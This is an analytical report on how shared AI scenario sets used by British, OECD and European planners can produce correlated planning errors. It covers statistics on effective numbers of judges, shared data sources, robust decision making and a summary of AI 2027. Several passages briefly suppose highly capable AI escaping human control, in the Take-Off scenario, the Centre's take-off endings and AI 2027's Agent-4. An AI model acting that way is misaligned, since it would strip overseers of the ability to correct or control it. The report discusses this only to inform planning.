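# Risks of correlated error when many institutions adopt the same AI scenarios

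## What scenarios are and how shared ones can make errors correlated

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast well. Planners describe several ways the coming years might go, then check whether their plans would hold up in each. Governments and companies have used the method for decades, and many now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where experts disagree about how fast the technology will advance and how it will affect jobs, security and trade. Good scenarios take time and expertise to write, so institutions often borrow them. When many institutions borrow the same scenarios, anything they omit may be missing from many plans at once. Whether this happens in practice, and how much harm it does, are open questions. Much of the reasoning about them comes from statistics and research on bank failures.

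### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is. An electricity grid company might forecast a 60% chance that data centres will double their demand for power by 2030. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, used to test plans. It does not have to be likely. The same company might write a three-page scenario for 2030 in which demand has doubled, the new power lines are years late and the largest customers are leaving the country. A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios published together to cover the range of uncertainty.

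Scenarios are most useful when the system being studied may itself change. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science, notes that most forecasting models project past trends forward. Users can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get high, medium and low results, but the assumed relationships between the parts of the system stay fixed, and the results become unreliable over longer periods. Scenario writers ask what would happen if those relationships changed, but they often don't estimate probabilities. For example, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios for British policymakers, does not estimate how likely any of them is.

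The usual test of a plan is a workshop of about two hours, which the manual calls policy stress-testing or wind tunnelling. After the organisers introduce the scenarios and policy options, participants split into groups, one for each scenario. Each group assumes its scenario has come true and judges every option robust, redundant or in need of modification. It may not change the scenario to make a favourite option work. The groups then combine their verdicts in a table with a row for each option and a column for each scenario. An option that works in every scenario can go ahead, one that works in none is revised, and one that works in some becomes a contingency plan or is redesigned. A large new power line to a data-centre district might be robust if demand doubles and redundant if it stalls, while a smaller line that the company can extend later might work in both scenarios.

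Planners who use scenarios still tend to need probabilities. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, points out that most strategies work in only some scenarios, so planners have to decide which scenarios are likelier. It recommends scenarios as a complement to forecasting, partly because they help people find the questions worth forecasting.

A set of scenarios can fail its users by omitting the future that actually happens, even though a scenario predicts nothing and so cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can. Some omission is unavoidable. Convergence Analysis describes a project in which Kilian and colleagues listed 14 features of the AI future, with 47 possible values between them. These combine into more than 15 million scenarios, which the project reduced to four. An institution that tests its plan against only a few scenarios leaves it untested against the rest, and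 if other institutions chose the same few, their plans have the same gap. Such a shared omission is one way to produce correlated error, which is the tendency of different judges or planners to be wrong at the same time and in the same direction.

### The four links in the worry

The case against shared scenarios is really a chain of four claims:

1. Many institutions use the same scenario set.
2. Their expectations become more alike.
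3. Their plans become more alike.
4. The plans fail together, at the same time and for the same reason (joint failure).

Each step from shared scenarios to correlated errors can fail, starting with adoption. GO-Science hopes its AI scenarios will serve as a "shared baseline" for planning across the British government, but that does not mean departments will use them. A department can cite the scenarios in its strategy without testing anything against them.

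It is also not obvious that a widely used set of scenarios makes expectations more alike. Contrasting scenarios should make expectations more varied, by reminding readers how much could happen. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) gives some reasons to doubt that they do. Decision-makers who receive several scenarios often anchor on one, and thinking a scenario through makes it feel more probable. Vivid detail strengthens the effect, even though each added event makes the whole story less likely to come true. But these findings are about how individuals think. They make convergence plausible without measuring it in institutions that share a set, and if each institution anchored on a different scenario, their expectations would diverge.

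Similar expectations can also lead to different plans. A health ministry and an insurer may both expect rapid progress in AI but have different things to protect, and GO-Science encourages policy teams to write more specific versions of its scenarios for their own sectors. Plans can converge even when expectations differ, for instance if a supervisor makes every firm prepare for a scenario that none of them believes. Montgomery and Nelson cite a Cold War case in which one story dominated. In 1960, 90% of the nuclear-war scenarios at RAND, an American research organisation, assumed a surprise attack on the United States. Nancy Kanwisher, whose analysis they draw on, thought such an attack very unlikely. She argued that planning for it led to weapons on hair-trigger alert and command structures built for speed, which made an accidental launch more probable.

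Even identical plans fail together only if events depart from the scenario in a way that hurts all of them. Some preparations, such as spare cash or staff, help in many futures that no scenario describes. Evidence that many institutions use the same scenarios therefore shows little about whether they will fail together, unless there is also evidence that the scenarios led them to similar plans and that the same events would make those plans fail.

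### How many independent judgments a group is worth

The loss from correlated error is easiest to calculate for a group of experts who estimate the same quantity. Suppose there are n of them, and their errors average out to zero in the long run. Each expert's error has variance σ² (its average squared size), and any two experts' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of all the errors contains n variances, one for each expert, and n(n − 1) covariances of size rσ², one for each ordered pair:

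Variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²

To get from the sum to the average, divide by n²:

Variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The average of m fully independent experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

This m, the effective number, is how many fully independent judgments would be as informative as the n correlated ones. Twenty experts with r = 0.1 are equivalent to 20/2.9, or about 6.9, independent experts. With r = 0.5, they are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

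Adding experts does not solve the problem, because the effective number approaches 1/r as n grows and never exceeds it. The ceiling is 10 when r = 0.1 and 2 when r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, five experts count as about 1.7 independent ones, and fifteen more add only about 0.2. This happens because each error has a part that everyone shares and a part specific to the individual. Averaging tends to cancel the individual parts but leaves the shared part, and r is the shared part's fraction of the variance. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an extreme example in which twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones would, yet averaging cuts their random noise to 0.29 of a single member's. The panel's average would therefore look precise but be nearly as biased as any one member's judgment.

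Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called these limits "remarkably low". The same effect appears in AI models that grade other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten such judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a ceiling of about 2.6 independent judges. Its first five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent ones, and the other four added 0.22.

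The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. Hossain and colleagues warn against treating 1/r as a general ceiling when correlations vary. In their data, for example, six of the strongest models were equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges, but adding five weaker ones raised the figure to 3.8 because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. People assembling advice can therefore gain more from a few judges of a different kind than from many of the same kind.

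### Where the correlation comes from

Errors can become correlated without any contact between the people who make them. It is enough that they rely on a common source: a dataset, paper, model or expert group on which several apparently separate scenarios or forecasts rest. Two ministries may commission two reports from two consultancies and get the same mistake twice, because both consultancies took their figures for computing costs from one paper. (Where the common source is a single algorithm, computer scientists speak of algorithmic monoculture.)

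Imitation is a second way that errors become correlated. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research by Lorenz and colleagues on groups whose members could see one another's predictions. The predictions became more positively correlated, and the group's accuracy could fall. Copying is sometimes reasonable, since a neighbour may know more. People are said to herd when they move their stated judgments closer to those of others than their own evidence supports, and economists have modelled when forecasters do this.

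Institutions sometimes also benefit from matching one another. In a Bank of England working paper, Acharya and Yorulmazer find that when only a few banks fail, the surviving banks can buy them, but when many fail, the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of them. Banks that foresee this have a reason to take the same risks as everyone else. The Minneapolis Fed's *Too Correlated to Fail* gives an example with mortgages. If every bank has bought mortgages in Florida and those mortgages default, the government must step in. A bank that bought in New York instead would fail alone and without help if its mortgages defaulted. It is therefore rational for a banker to buy in Florida, even if New York seems no riskier. Shared scenarios may offer a milder incentive of this kind, because an official whose plan failed under the standard scenario has an excuse that an official with a private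 scenario lacks. A published scenario can also become a focal point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to do so. Formal economic models of public signals describe a related effect.

The remedy depends on what made the errors correlated. Collecting judgments in private, before anyone sees anyone else's, prevents imitation. It doesn't remove the influence of a paper everyone has already read, or stop people from guessing the safe answer and giving it if they gain by doing so.

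### Ten plans, separate errors and shared ones

The effective number describes how much a group knows, but working out how many of its plans will fail requires a different calculation. Take ten institutions, each with a 10% chance that its plan will fail. On average one plan fails, whether the errors are independent or correlated.

The spread around the average changes greatly. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly five plans fail is 252 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.15%, where 252 is the number of ways to choose five institutions out of ten. Including the cases of six to ten failures brings the chance of at least five to 0.16%. If instead all ten plans rest on one error, they all succeed or all fail, and the chance of at least five failures is the chance of that error, 10%, which is about sixty times as high.

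Now suppose the shared scenario is better than the ones the institutions would have written themselves, and halves each institution's risk to 5%.

| Each plan's risk | Errors | Average number of failures | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that at least five fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Independent | 1 | 65% | 0.16% |
| 10% | All shared | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | Independent | 0.5 | 40% | 0.006% |
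| 5% | All shared | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |

Each institution is less likely to fail than before, and the average number of failures has halved. Yet the chance that at least five fail is 5%, about thirty times what it was when each institution made its own, worse plan. An institution that looked only at its own risk would see the improvement and miss this increase.

Complete sharing is an extreme assumption, but relaxing it lowers the risk of joint failure less than one might expect. If a shared error accounts for only half of each plan's 10% risk and the rest is independent, the chance of at least five failures is still just over 5%, and almost all of that chance comes from the shared error.

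*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) found the same tension in a model of banks. A bank that spreads its money over many kinds of asset lowers its own chance of failure, but if many banks spread their money in similar ways, the chance that several fail at once can rise.

### When joint failure is worse than scattered failure

Nothing so far shows that joint failure is worse than separate failures. If harm is proportional to the number of failed plans, occasional failures of all ten plans at once do the same harm on average as failures that happen one at a time. The table even gives a reason to share. With a 10% risk each, independent planners see at least one failure 65% of the time, while planners who share everything see one only 10% of the time.

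The balance shifts when institutions rely on one another for help. US states do so through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, an agreement to lend people and equipment in disasters. According to CSG Midwest's *COVID-19 pandemic strained usual interstate resource sharing during emergencies* (2020), more than half of the states asked for help between 2016 and 2019, every state but one gave it, and more than 29,000 people travelled to states in need. Then the pandemic reached every state. In *COVID-19*, testimony to Congress for the US Government Accountability Office, Currie (2020) counted 57 major disaster declarations in force at once, covering every state for the first time. States found they had to keep medical staff and supplies at home. Some lending continued, and California sent ventilators to Illinois and a few other states that the virus hit hard early. The episode shows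 that mutual aid that works well for local emergencies can shrink when every state needs help at once. It isn't evidence of how plans become alike, because the states' simultaneous need didn't come from a planning error.

Harm can also rise faster than the number of failures. Beale and colleagues assume this about banks, reasoning that economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately as more of them fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that harm equals the square of the number of failed plans. If ten plans each have a 10% risk of failure, the average harm is 1.9 units when they fail independently and 10 units when they all share one error. The better shared scenario, with its 5% risk, lowers the average to 5 units. It would have to cut each plan's risk to 1.9% to match the independent plans.

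### What institutions gain by sharing

Shared scenarios also have benefits, most obviously that they make plans easier to compare. A finance ministry that receives twenty departmental plans, each tested against different futures, cannot easily tell whether the differences lie in the plans themselves or only in their assumptions. This is part of what GO-Science has in mind when it offers its AI scenarios to promote "consistency and coherence" in long-term planning.

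Shared scenarios can also help institutions coordinate on matters where they do better by acting alike. During the pandemic, seven northeastern states worked together on reopening, and CSG Midwest gives beaches and restaurants as an example. If one state opened its beaches several days before its neighbour, crowds would converge on them, so it might be better for both to open on the same day. Planners who use the same scenario can find such cases sooner.

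Ready-made scenarios also save time and staff. GO-Science estimates that building scenarios takes at least eight to twelve people and a workshop of four to five hours, plus time to write them up, and that a full project that builds new scenarios and tests policies against them takes several weeks. With ready-made scenarios, a team can do the testing in a day, and many small agencies would otherwise do no testing at all.

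The best reason to share scenarios may be their quality. More than 70 experts contributed to GO-Science's first set of AI scenarios, far more than a single policy team could gather. A good exercise can also expose gaps even if its story never comes true. Montgomery and Nelson mention Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise in which American policymakers played through a fictional smallpox attack. It revealed that hospitals had no surge capacity and that state and federal authorities would come into conflict.

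The larger the gain in quality, the more independence it is worth giving up. Hossain and colleagues' tests of AI judges give a rough idea of this tradeoff. On one set of questions, three of the strongest models, equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, reached the right answer by majority vote 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, did so 91.5% of the time. On a second set, where the strong models' lead in accuracy was much smaller, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

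## The AI scenario sets that governments use

On 15 June 2026, GO-Science published the five AI scenarios that it hopes will become a shared baseline across the British government. Two other sets cover similar topics. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths for AI progress and was written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios and was written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

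Consulting all three may protect an official against any one group's mistakes. How much it does so depends on where their material came from, and on whether anyone plans with the scenarios or only cites them.

### Six uncertainties and three paths

GO-Science started from six critical uncertainties, which are factors that will strongly shape AI's future and that nobody can yet settle. They are how capable AI systems become, who has access to them, how secure they are, how widely people adopt them, how many workers they displace and how far countries cooperate. Each has a five-point scale that runs from the lowest to the highest outcome GO-Science found plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 therefore means AI that is substantially better than the AI of June 2026.

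| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores give three paths. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If progress accelerates sharply, AI outperforms experts at nearly all of them.

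Two scenarios share the middle path but end differently. In Augmented Growth, people keep directing most of the work, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms replace workers with AI, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit goes overseas. A department that tested a retraining programme against both might learn that the programme's success depends more on how employers use AI than on what AI can do.

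GO-Science assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

### How experts cut 32 futures to five

Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, so the choice of five scenarios matters a good deal. Much of that choice dates from 2023, when officials wrote the first version, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). That version used five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Officials compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

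The procedure can remove combinations that make no sense, which is harmless, but it can also remove sensible ones that attract few votes, and those futures then disappear from the plans of everyone who uses the set. GO-Science worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and it acknowledged that it might have missed evidence or perspectives. It also deliberately left out largely benign futures because it wanted scenarios that would put policies under strain.

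For the 2026 version, GO-Science rewrote the evidence and the stories but kept most of the structure. It separated job displacement from adoption, which raised the number of uncertainties to six. Four of the five scenarios are clearly based on 2023 scenarios. For example, "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, and "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, with its capability score cut from 3 to 1. Only Augmented Growth is new, and GO-Science added it to balance risks with opportunities. GO-Science's account of the update mentions workshops and peer review but no second vote, so some judgments that a group made in a hurry in 2023 still shape the scenarios departments see in 2026.

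### The OECD's paths and the Centre's stories

Hobbs and colleagues considered only what AI will be able to do. They described four paths to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They scored each path on nine abilities, from language to robotic intelligence, and added eight variants, including a "Forgetful AI" and one that works only in digital environments. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends, using information up to October 2025. They assigned no probabilities and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four paths.

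Unlike the British set, the OECD paths include a stall, which would leave AI in 2030 roughly where it was in 2025. But a ministry can learn little from them about who will control AI or whose jobs it will affect.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI can automate AI research and whether the United States holds only a narrow lead over China. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It then discarded pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types, and revised these with a panel of 20 experts. The resulting five scenarios have two endings each and range from a plateau to a take-off, again without probabilities.

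One combination the Centre discarded was a future in which powerful open models (ones that anyone can download and modify) spread without large-scale misuse. The Centre did not consider such futures unlikely, but it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Leaving them out was sensible, but it can hide a possibility that some readers need to consider. A ministry deciding whether to build public services on open models would want to see futures both with and without large-scale misuse.

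### Sources that the three sets share

Some of the same people worked on more than one of the scenario sets. Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD paper, also contributed to the Centre's scenarios and advised on or reviewed the British ones. His co-author Dexter Docherty contributed to the Centre's set too, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence took part in both the Centre's and the British review. The Centre also consulted people who wrote AI 2027, the most widely discussed single AI scenario.

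The texts overlap too. GO-Science cites the OECD paper, and some of the capability descriptions match almost word for word. Both describe a fastest path on which "AI-guided robots can handle complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments", and a path of continued progress on which AI does digital work that would take a person a month. The British set adds a great deal about jobs, security and politics, but its capability descriptions look more like an adaptation of the OECD's than an independent assessment.

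The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science of AI risk chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is another link between the sets. Its writing team advised the OECD authors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* then included the four OECD scenarios, so an adviser who finds them in both the OECD paper and the 2026 report has not found independent support for them. GO-Science cites both publications. The Centre for Future Generations built its risk assessment on the 2025 edition of the Safety Report.

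Two research groups supply many of the numbers. Epoch AI tracks the computing power, data and money that go into AI. METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and then has AI models attempt the same ones. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. It may finish them much faster, and it may still fail at many shorter ones.

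| Shared source | UK set | OECD set | Centre's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 12-hour horizon; doubling every seven months | Doubling every seven months; a chart of the four paths by task length | Doubling every seven months |
| Epoch AI | Eleven entries in the reference list | Growth in computing power, data and model size | Growth in computing power; a ceiling for 2030 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Cites the 2025 and 2026 editions | Advice from its writers; included in the 2026 edition | Basis of the risk assessment (2025 edition) |
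| Hamish Hobbs | Reviewer or adviser | Lead author | Contributor |

Sharing these sources is reasonable, because few organisations measure such things and a set that ignored METR and Epoch AI would probably be worse. But when a shared figure goes out of date, every set that uses it errs in the same direction.

The seven-month doubling time may be an example. If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

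H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

GO-Science reports a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or about 7.5 doublings, so the doubling time, d, is about 3.1 months. Elsewhere in the same document, GO-Science gives it as about seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) puts it at about 3.6 months.

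From 12 hours in February 2026, AI's time horizon would have to double 3.8 more times to reach one working month (about 167 hours). That would happen in spring 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, or in spring 2027 if each takes 3.6 months. Planners who took the older seven-month figure from any of the three sets would all expect it about a year later than METR's newer estimate implies.

This error may not carry over directly into the scenarios, though. GO-Science warns that METR's data cover structured tasks such as software, and that its own paths are not simple extrapolations from any one benchmark. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also observed in a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often disagree sharply about AI timelines and risk. Nobody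 has measured how strongly the errors of the three sets correlate. If the correlation were 0.5, the three sets would be equivalent to 1.5 independent sets by the formula for the effective number.

### Who plans with them, and who only cites them

The best-documented user is Britain's Department of Health and Social Care, whose staff described their exercise in the GO-Science report. They chose three of the five scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended them further into the future. They also reinterpreted the uncertainties for hospitals and social care. For example, global cooperation partly became a question of whether the country builds or buys its AI. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others to check whether the futures were credible and complete.

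The staff assumed that advanced AI would exist and that the health service needed to decide how to deploy it. They therefore dropped both scenarios in which progress slows, so this exercise tested no health policy against a slowdown.

The case is evidence both for and against a risk of correlated error. The department adapted the baseline heavily, so its plans may differ a lot from those of other departments. But GO-Science published the exercise as an example for others to follow. If they copy the shortcut as well as the method, many plans will omit the same two futures. The account also does not mention any policy that the department changed as a result of the exercise.

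GO-Science says that departments across government have used the 2023 set to stress-test policies and that the set is in regular demand, but it describes no other exercise. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, joined the workshops for the new set, which shows that they helped to write it but not that they use it for planning.

On 26 March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop on AI and national security for about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports that the participants worked through five scenarios prepared for the day. It cites the OECD paper and the Centre's set as examples of scenario work, but the workshop took place before either came out, so the citations don't show that Canada used either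 set.

The Canadian scenarios are not fully independent either. Cass-Beggs, one of the two authors, used to run strategic foresight at the OECD, and both were on the Centre's expert panel. Their five capability paths are a stall, a plateau, and fast, accelerating and exponential progress. These are close to the OECD's four, with one more at the top.

The evidence therefore only partly establishes the first link in the chain, that many institutions use the same scenarios. Many of the people who write scenarios for governments read one another's work and advise one another, but only one department has shown in any detail how it used a set of scenarios.

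### What five futures show and what they hide

A scenario set like the British one probably leads an individual official to consider more possible futures. Someone who expects AI to disappoint has to plan for a world in which it outperforms experts, and an enthusiast has to plan for Slow Burn, where a market correction in 2028 hurts investment and adoption stays low. GO-Science also provides an exercise for events outside the five scenarios. Officials consider what would happen if a policy that everyone expects to work failed, a trend that everyone expects to continue stopped, or something unexpected occurred. A department that took this exercise seriously could find gaps that GO-Science had missed.

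A better, shared set of scenarios makes each department less likely to miss the kind of future that arrives, but it may leave the government as a whole worse off, as happened with the ten plans that rested on one error. If the shared set omits that future, every department misses it. When departments write their own scenarios, somebody in government has probably thought about that future and can brief the others.

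If each department wrote its own AI scenarios, this would protect against shared errors less than it appears to, because staff would read the same METR charts and consult the same experts. The more the departments' sources overlap, the less the government gives up by having them share one set of scenarios.

The three sets share some omissions. They concentrate on the years to about 2030, although GO-Science adds short outlooks to 2040 and the Centre follows some stories into the early 2030s. That period is long enough for planning a budget, but too short for planning a medical school or a power station, whose benefits take longer to arrive. All three sets also distinguish their scenarios mainly by how fast AI improves.

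A less obvious assumption is that better AI brings wider use. In the British table, no scenario with a capability score above 1 has an adoption score below 4. GO-Science lists this among its limitations, because very capable AI might see little use if access is restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. The Centre for Future Generations considered the number of AI users as a separate factor but dropped it because it judged that the number depended heavily on capability. The OECD's paths cover only capability, so they don't fill the gap. A planner could test a policy against every scenario in all three sets without considering a case in which AI is very capable but the courts or the public will not let most organisations rely on it.

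Elsewhere, a reader who consults more than one set can fill some of the gaps in each, even though the sets are closely related. The only British scenario with a capability score of 5 has a security score of 1, so in that set highly capable AI always comes with a loss of control. The Centre's take-off scenario, however, has one ending in which very capable AI still acts broadly in people's interests. The OECD's stall scenario covers the very slow future missing from the British set.

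### Testing the slow scenarios against late 2026

In the lowest British capability setting, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Less than six months after GO-Science published this setting, AI systems had settled several famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. How strongly these results count against the setting depends on how much people contributed to them.

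In two cases, a mathematician guided the AI. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic guided the company's model Claude towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Radar Digital (December 2026) reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* that Carlo Pagano guided a team of Google DeepMind's AI agents to a proof of one case of that conjecture, which is in number theory.

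In a third case, an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that overturned two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The known human work came afterwards, when Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

The human share is less clear for three other results:

- OpenAI (October 2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus.
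- Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.
- An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in topology, as GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

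In mathematics, the AI of December 2026 already looks more like what GO-Science's middle path describes for 2030 than what its slow path does. GO-Science assumes that AI will beat experts in fields where a computer can check the answers, and computers checked most of these proofs. But its examples of such fields on the slow path are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, and mathematics appears only on the middle path. A defender of the British setting can argue that the AI did not work "autonomously", since people steered it in at least two cases and presumably chose many of the problems.

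AI developers are unlikely to lose an ability they have already demonstrated, so this part of the slow path needs correcting even if progress stops. The correction matters to a research funder but much less to a department testing a plan for office jobs, because the weak adoption in Slow Burn comes mostly from law, public opinion and unreliable systems.

The METR comparison is harder to interpret because METR measured the later figure on new, harder tasks. GO-Science cites a 12-hour horizon for February 2026, and METR's November report puts public models at up to 27 hours. Taken at face value, that is little more than one doubling in nine months, which would fit the old seven-month pace. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would have reached about 68 hours. A department that tracked the headline figure might conclude that progress had slowed, when METR reports that it is fast.

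The slowdowns in the other sets did not happen on schedule. In the scenario that the OECD contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI development stalls after 2025 because it hits fundamental limits. In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a shortage of data and investment has flattened progress by late 2026. GO-Science wrote later and had its slowdown begin only after 2028, so its timing is still possible.

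All three slow futures have therefore erred in the same direction, towards too little progress. This is weaker evidence of correlated error than it may seem, because a slow scenario is supposed to sit near the edge of what is plausible, and each set also contains faster paths that fit 2026 better. A plan that works in all five British scenarios is also no worse because one of them is partly out of date. But if events overtake the slowest future and nobody replaces it, the set covers less of the uncertainty it was meant to span, and every department that relies on it has the same gap.

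### Review dates, rival sets and robust decision making

The simplest remedy is to review the scenarios more often. GO-Science developed its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they recommend using observable triggers. Two of their examples are AI completing software projects that last several weeks without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should lead planners to revise scenarios in which advanced AI is far away.

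GO-Science could add its own trigger by listing what AI cannot do in its slowest scenario and reviewing the scenario set when AI does one of those things. Relying on METR alone to detect this would restore the dependence on a common source, so the triggers should also include other kinds of measures, such as company records of which tasks staff hand over to AI.

Rival scenario sets would help more, but only if they were developed independently. A second team that interviewed the same 20 people and started from Epoch AI's charts would probably produce the same scenarios under new names. Sarma and colleagues suggest bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and specialists in complex systems. The teams could also draft their scenarios before reading the existing sets, and one team could organise its scenarios around adoption or law instead of capability. Rival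 sets would take more staff time and make plans harder to compare. A less demanding compromise is to keep the baseline and require each department to test its most important plans against one scenario from outside it.

Robust decision making goes further and reduces the dependence on published scenarios altogether. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed the method in the early 2000s. Planners begin with a plan and search for the futures that would break it:

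1. They list their options, the uncertainties that matter and the results they care about, and build a model that connects them.
2. They run every option through hundreds or thousands of futures. A computer generates these by varying each uncertainty separately, so the futures include combinations that no author would have thought to write up.
3. For each future they calculate each option's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best option for that future.
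4. They look for the conditions that the failures have in common. These conditions form a scenario, but one that describes the weakness of a particular plan.
5. They change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again, until they can accept the weaknesses that remain.

An office that processes benefit claims, for example, can keep its staff, automate at once, or automate in stages while keeping experienced people. The table gives invented costs in millions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

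| Option | AI stays weak | AI is strong and widely used | AI is strong but courts restrict it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the staff | 100 (0) | 150 (90) | 100 (0) | 90 |
| Automate at once | 120 (20) | 60 (0) | 190 (90) | 90 |
| Automate in stages | 115 (15) | 90 (30) | 115 (15) | 30 |

If the office looks only at the first two futures, where capability and adoption rise together as they do in the published sets, automating at once is the safest choice. Its largest regret is 20, compared with 30 for the staged plan. In the third future the system works, the staff leave, and then a court forbids automated decisions and the office has to rehire in a hurry. Once the office includes this future, the staged plan is clearly safer. (Choosing the smallest possible regret is only one rule. An office could also prefer the option that performs acceptably in the largest number of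 futures.)

The method needs analysts, time and a usable model, which many small agencies lack. It does not guarantee independent scenarios, because planners may take the model's figures from the same few sources, and somebody still has to think to include the courts among the uncertainties. But a benefits office and a hospital that use the method will find that their plans fail under different conditions, so each will end up with its own scenarios even if both started from the GO-Science baseline.

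## AI 2027 in public debate and policy

The scenario sets that governments use describe several futures and give none of them a probability. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead told one main story, month by month, about companies that build AI better than humans at everything, and offered it as their best guess. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", so the scenario is also partly a forecast. If any AI scenario could pull its readers' expectations towards the same date, this one probably could.

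### How the story runs

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. His co-authors were the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen, the student Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

They started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, and then kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story has five main steps:

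1. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds enormous data centres and trains AI mainly to speed up AI research.
2. By early 2026, AI assistants help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them.
3. In mid-2026 the Chinese government, whose best company is about six months behind, starts to nationalise AI research.
4. During 2027, AI takes over coding and then research itself. By September, a system called Agent-4 has made OpenBrain's research about 50 times faster.
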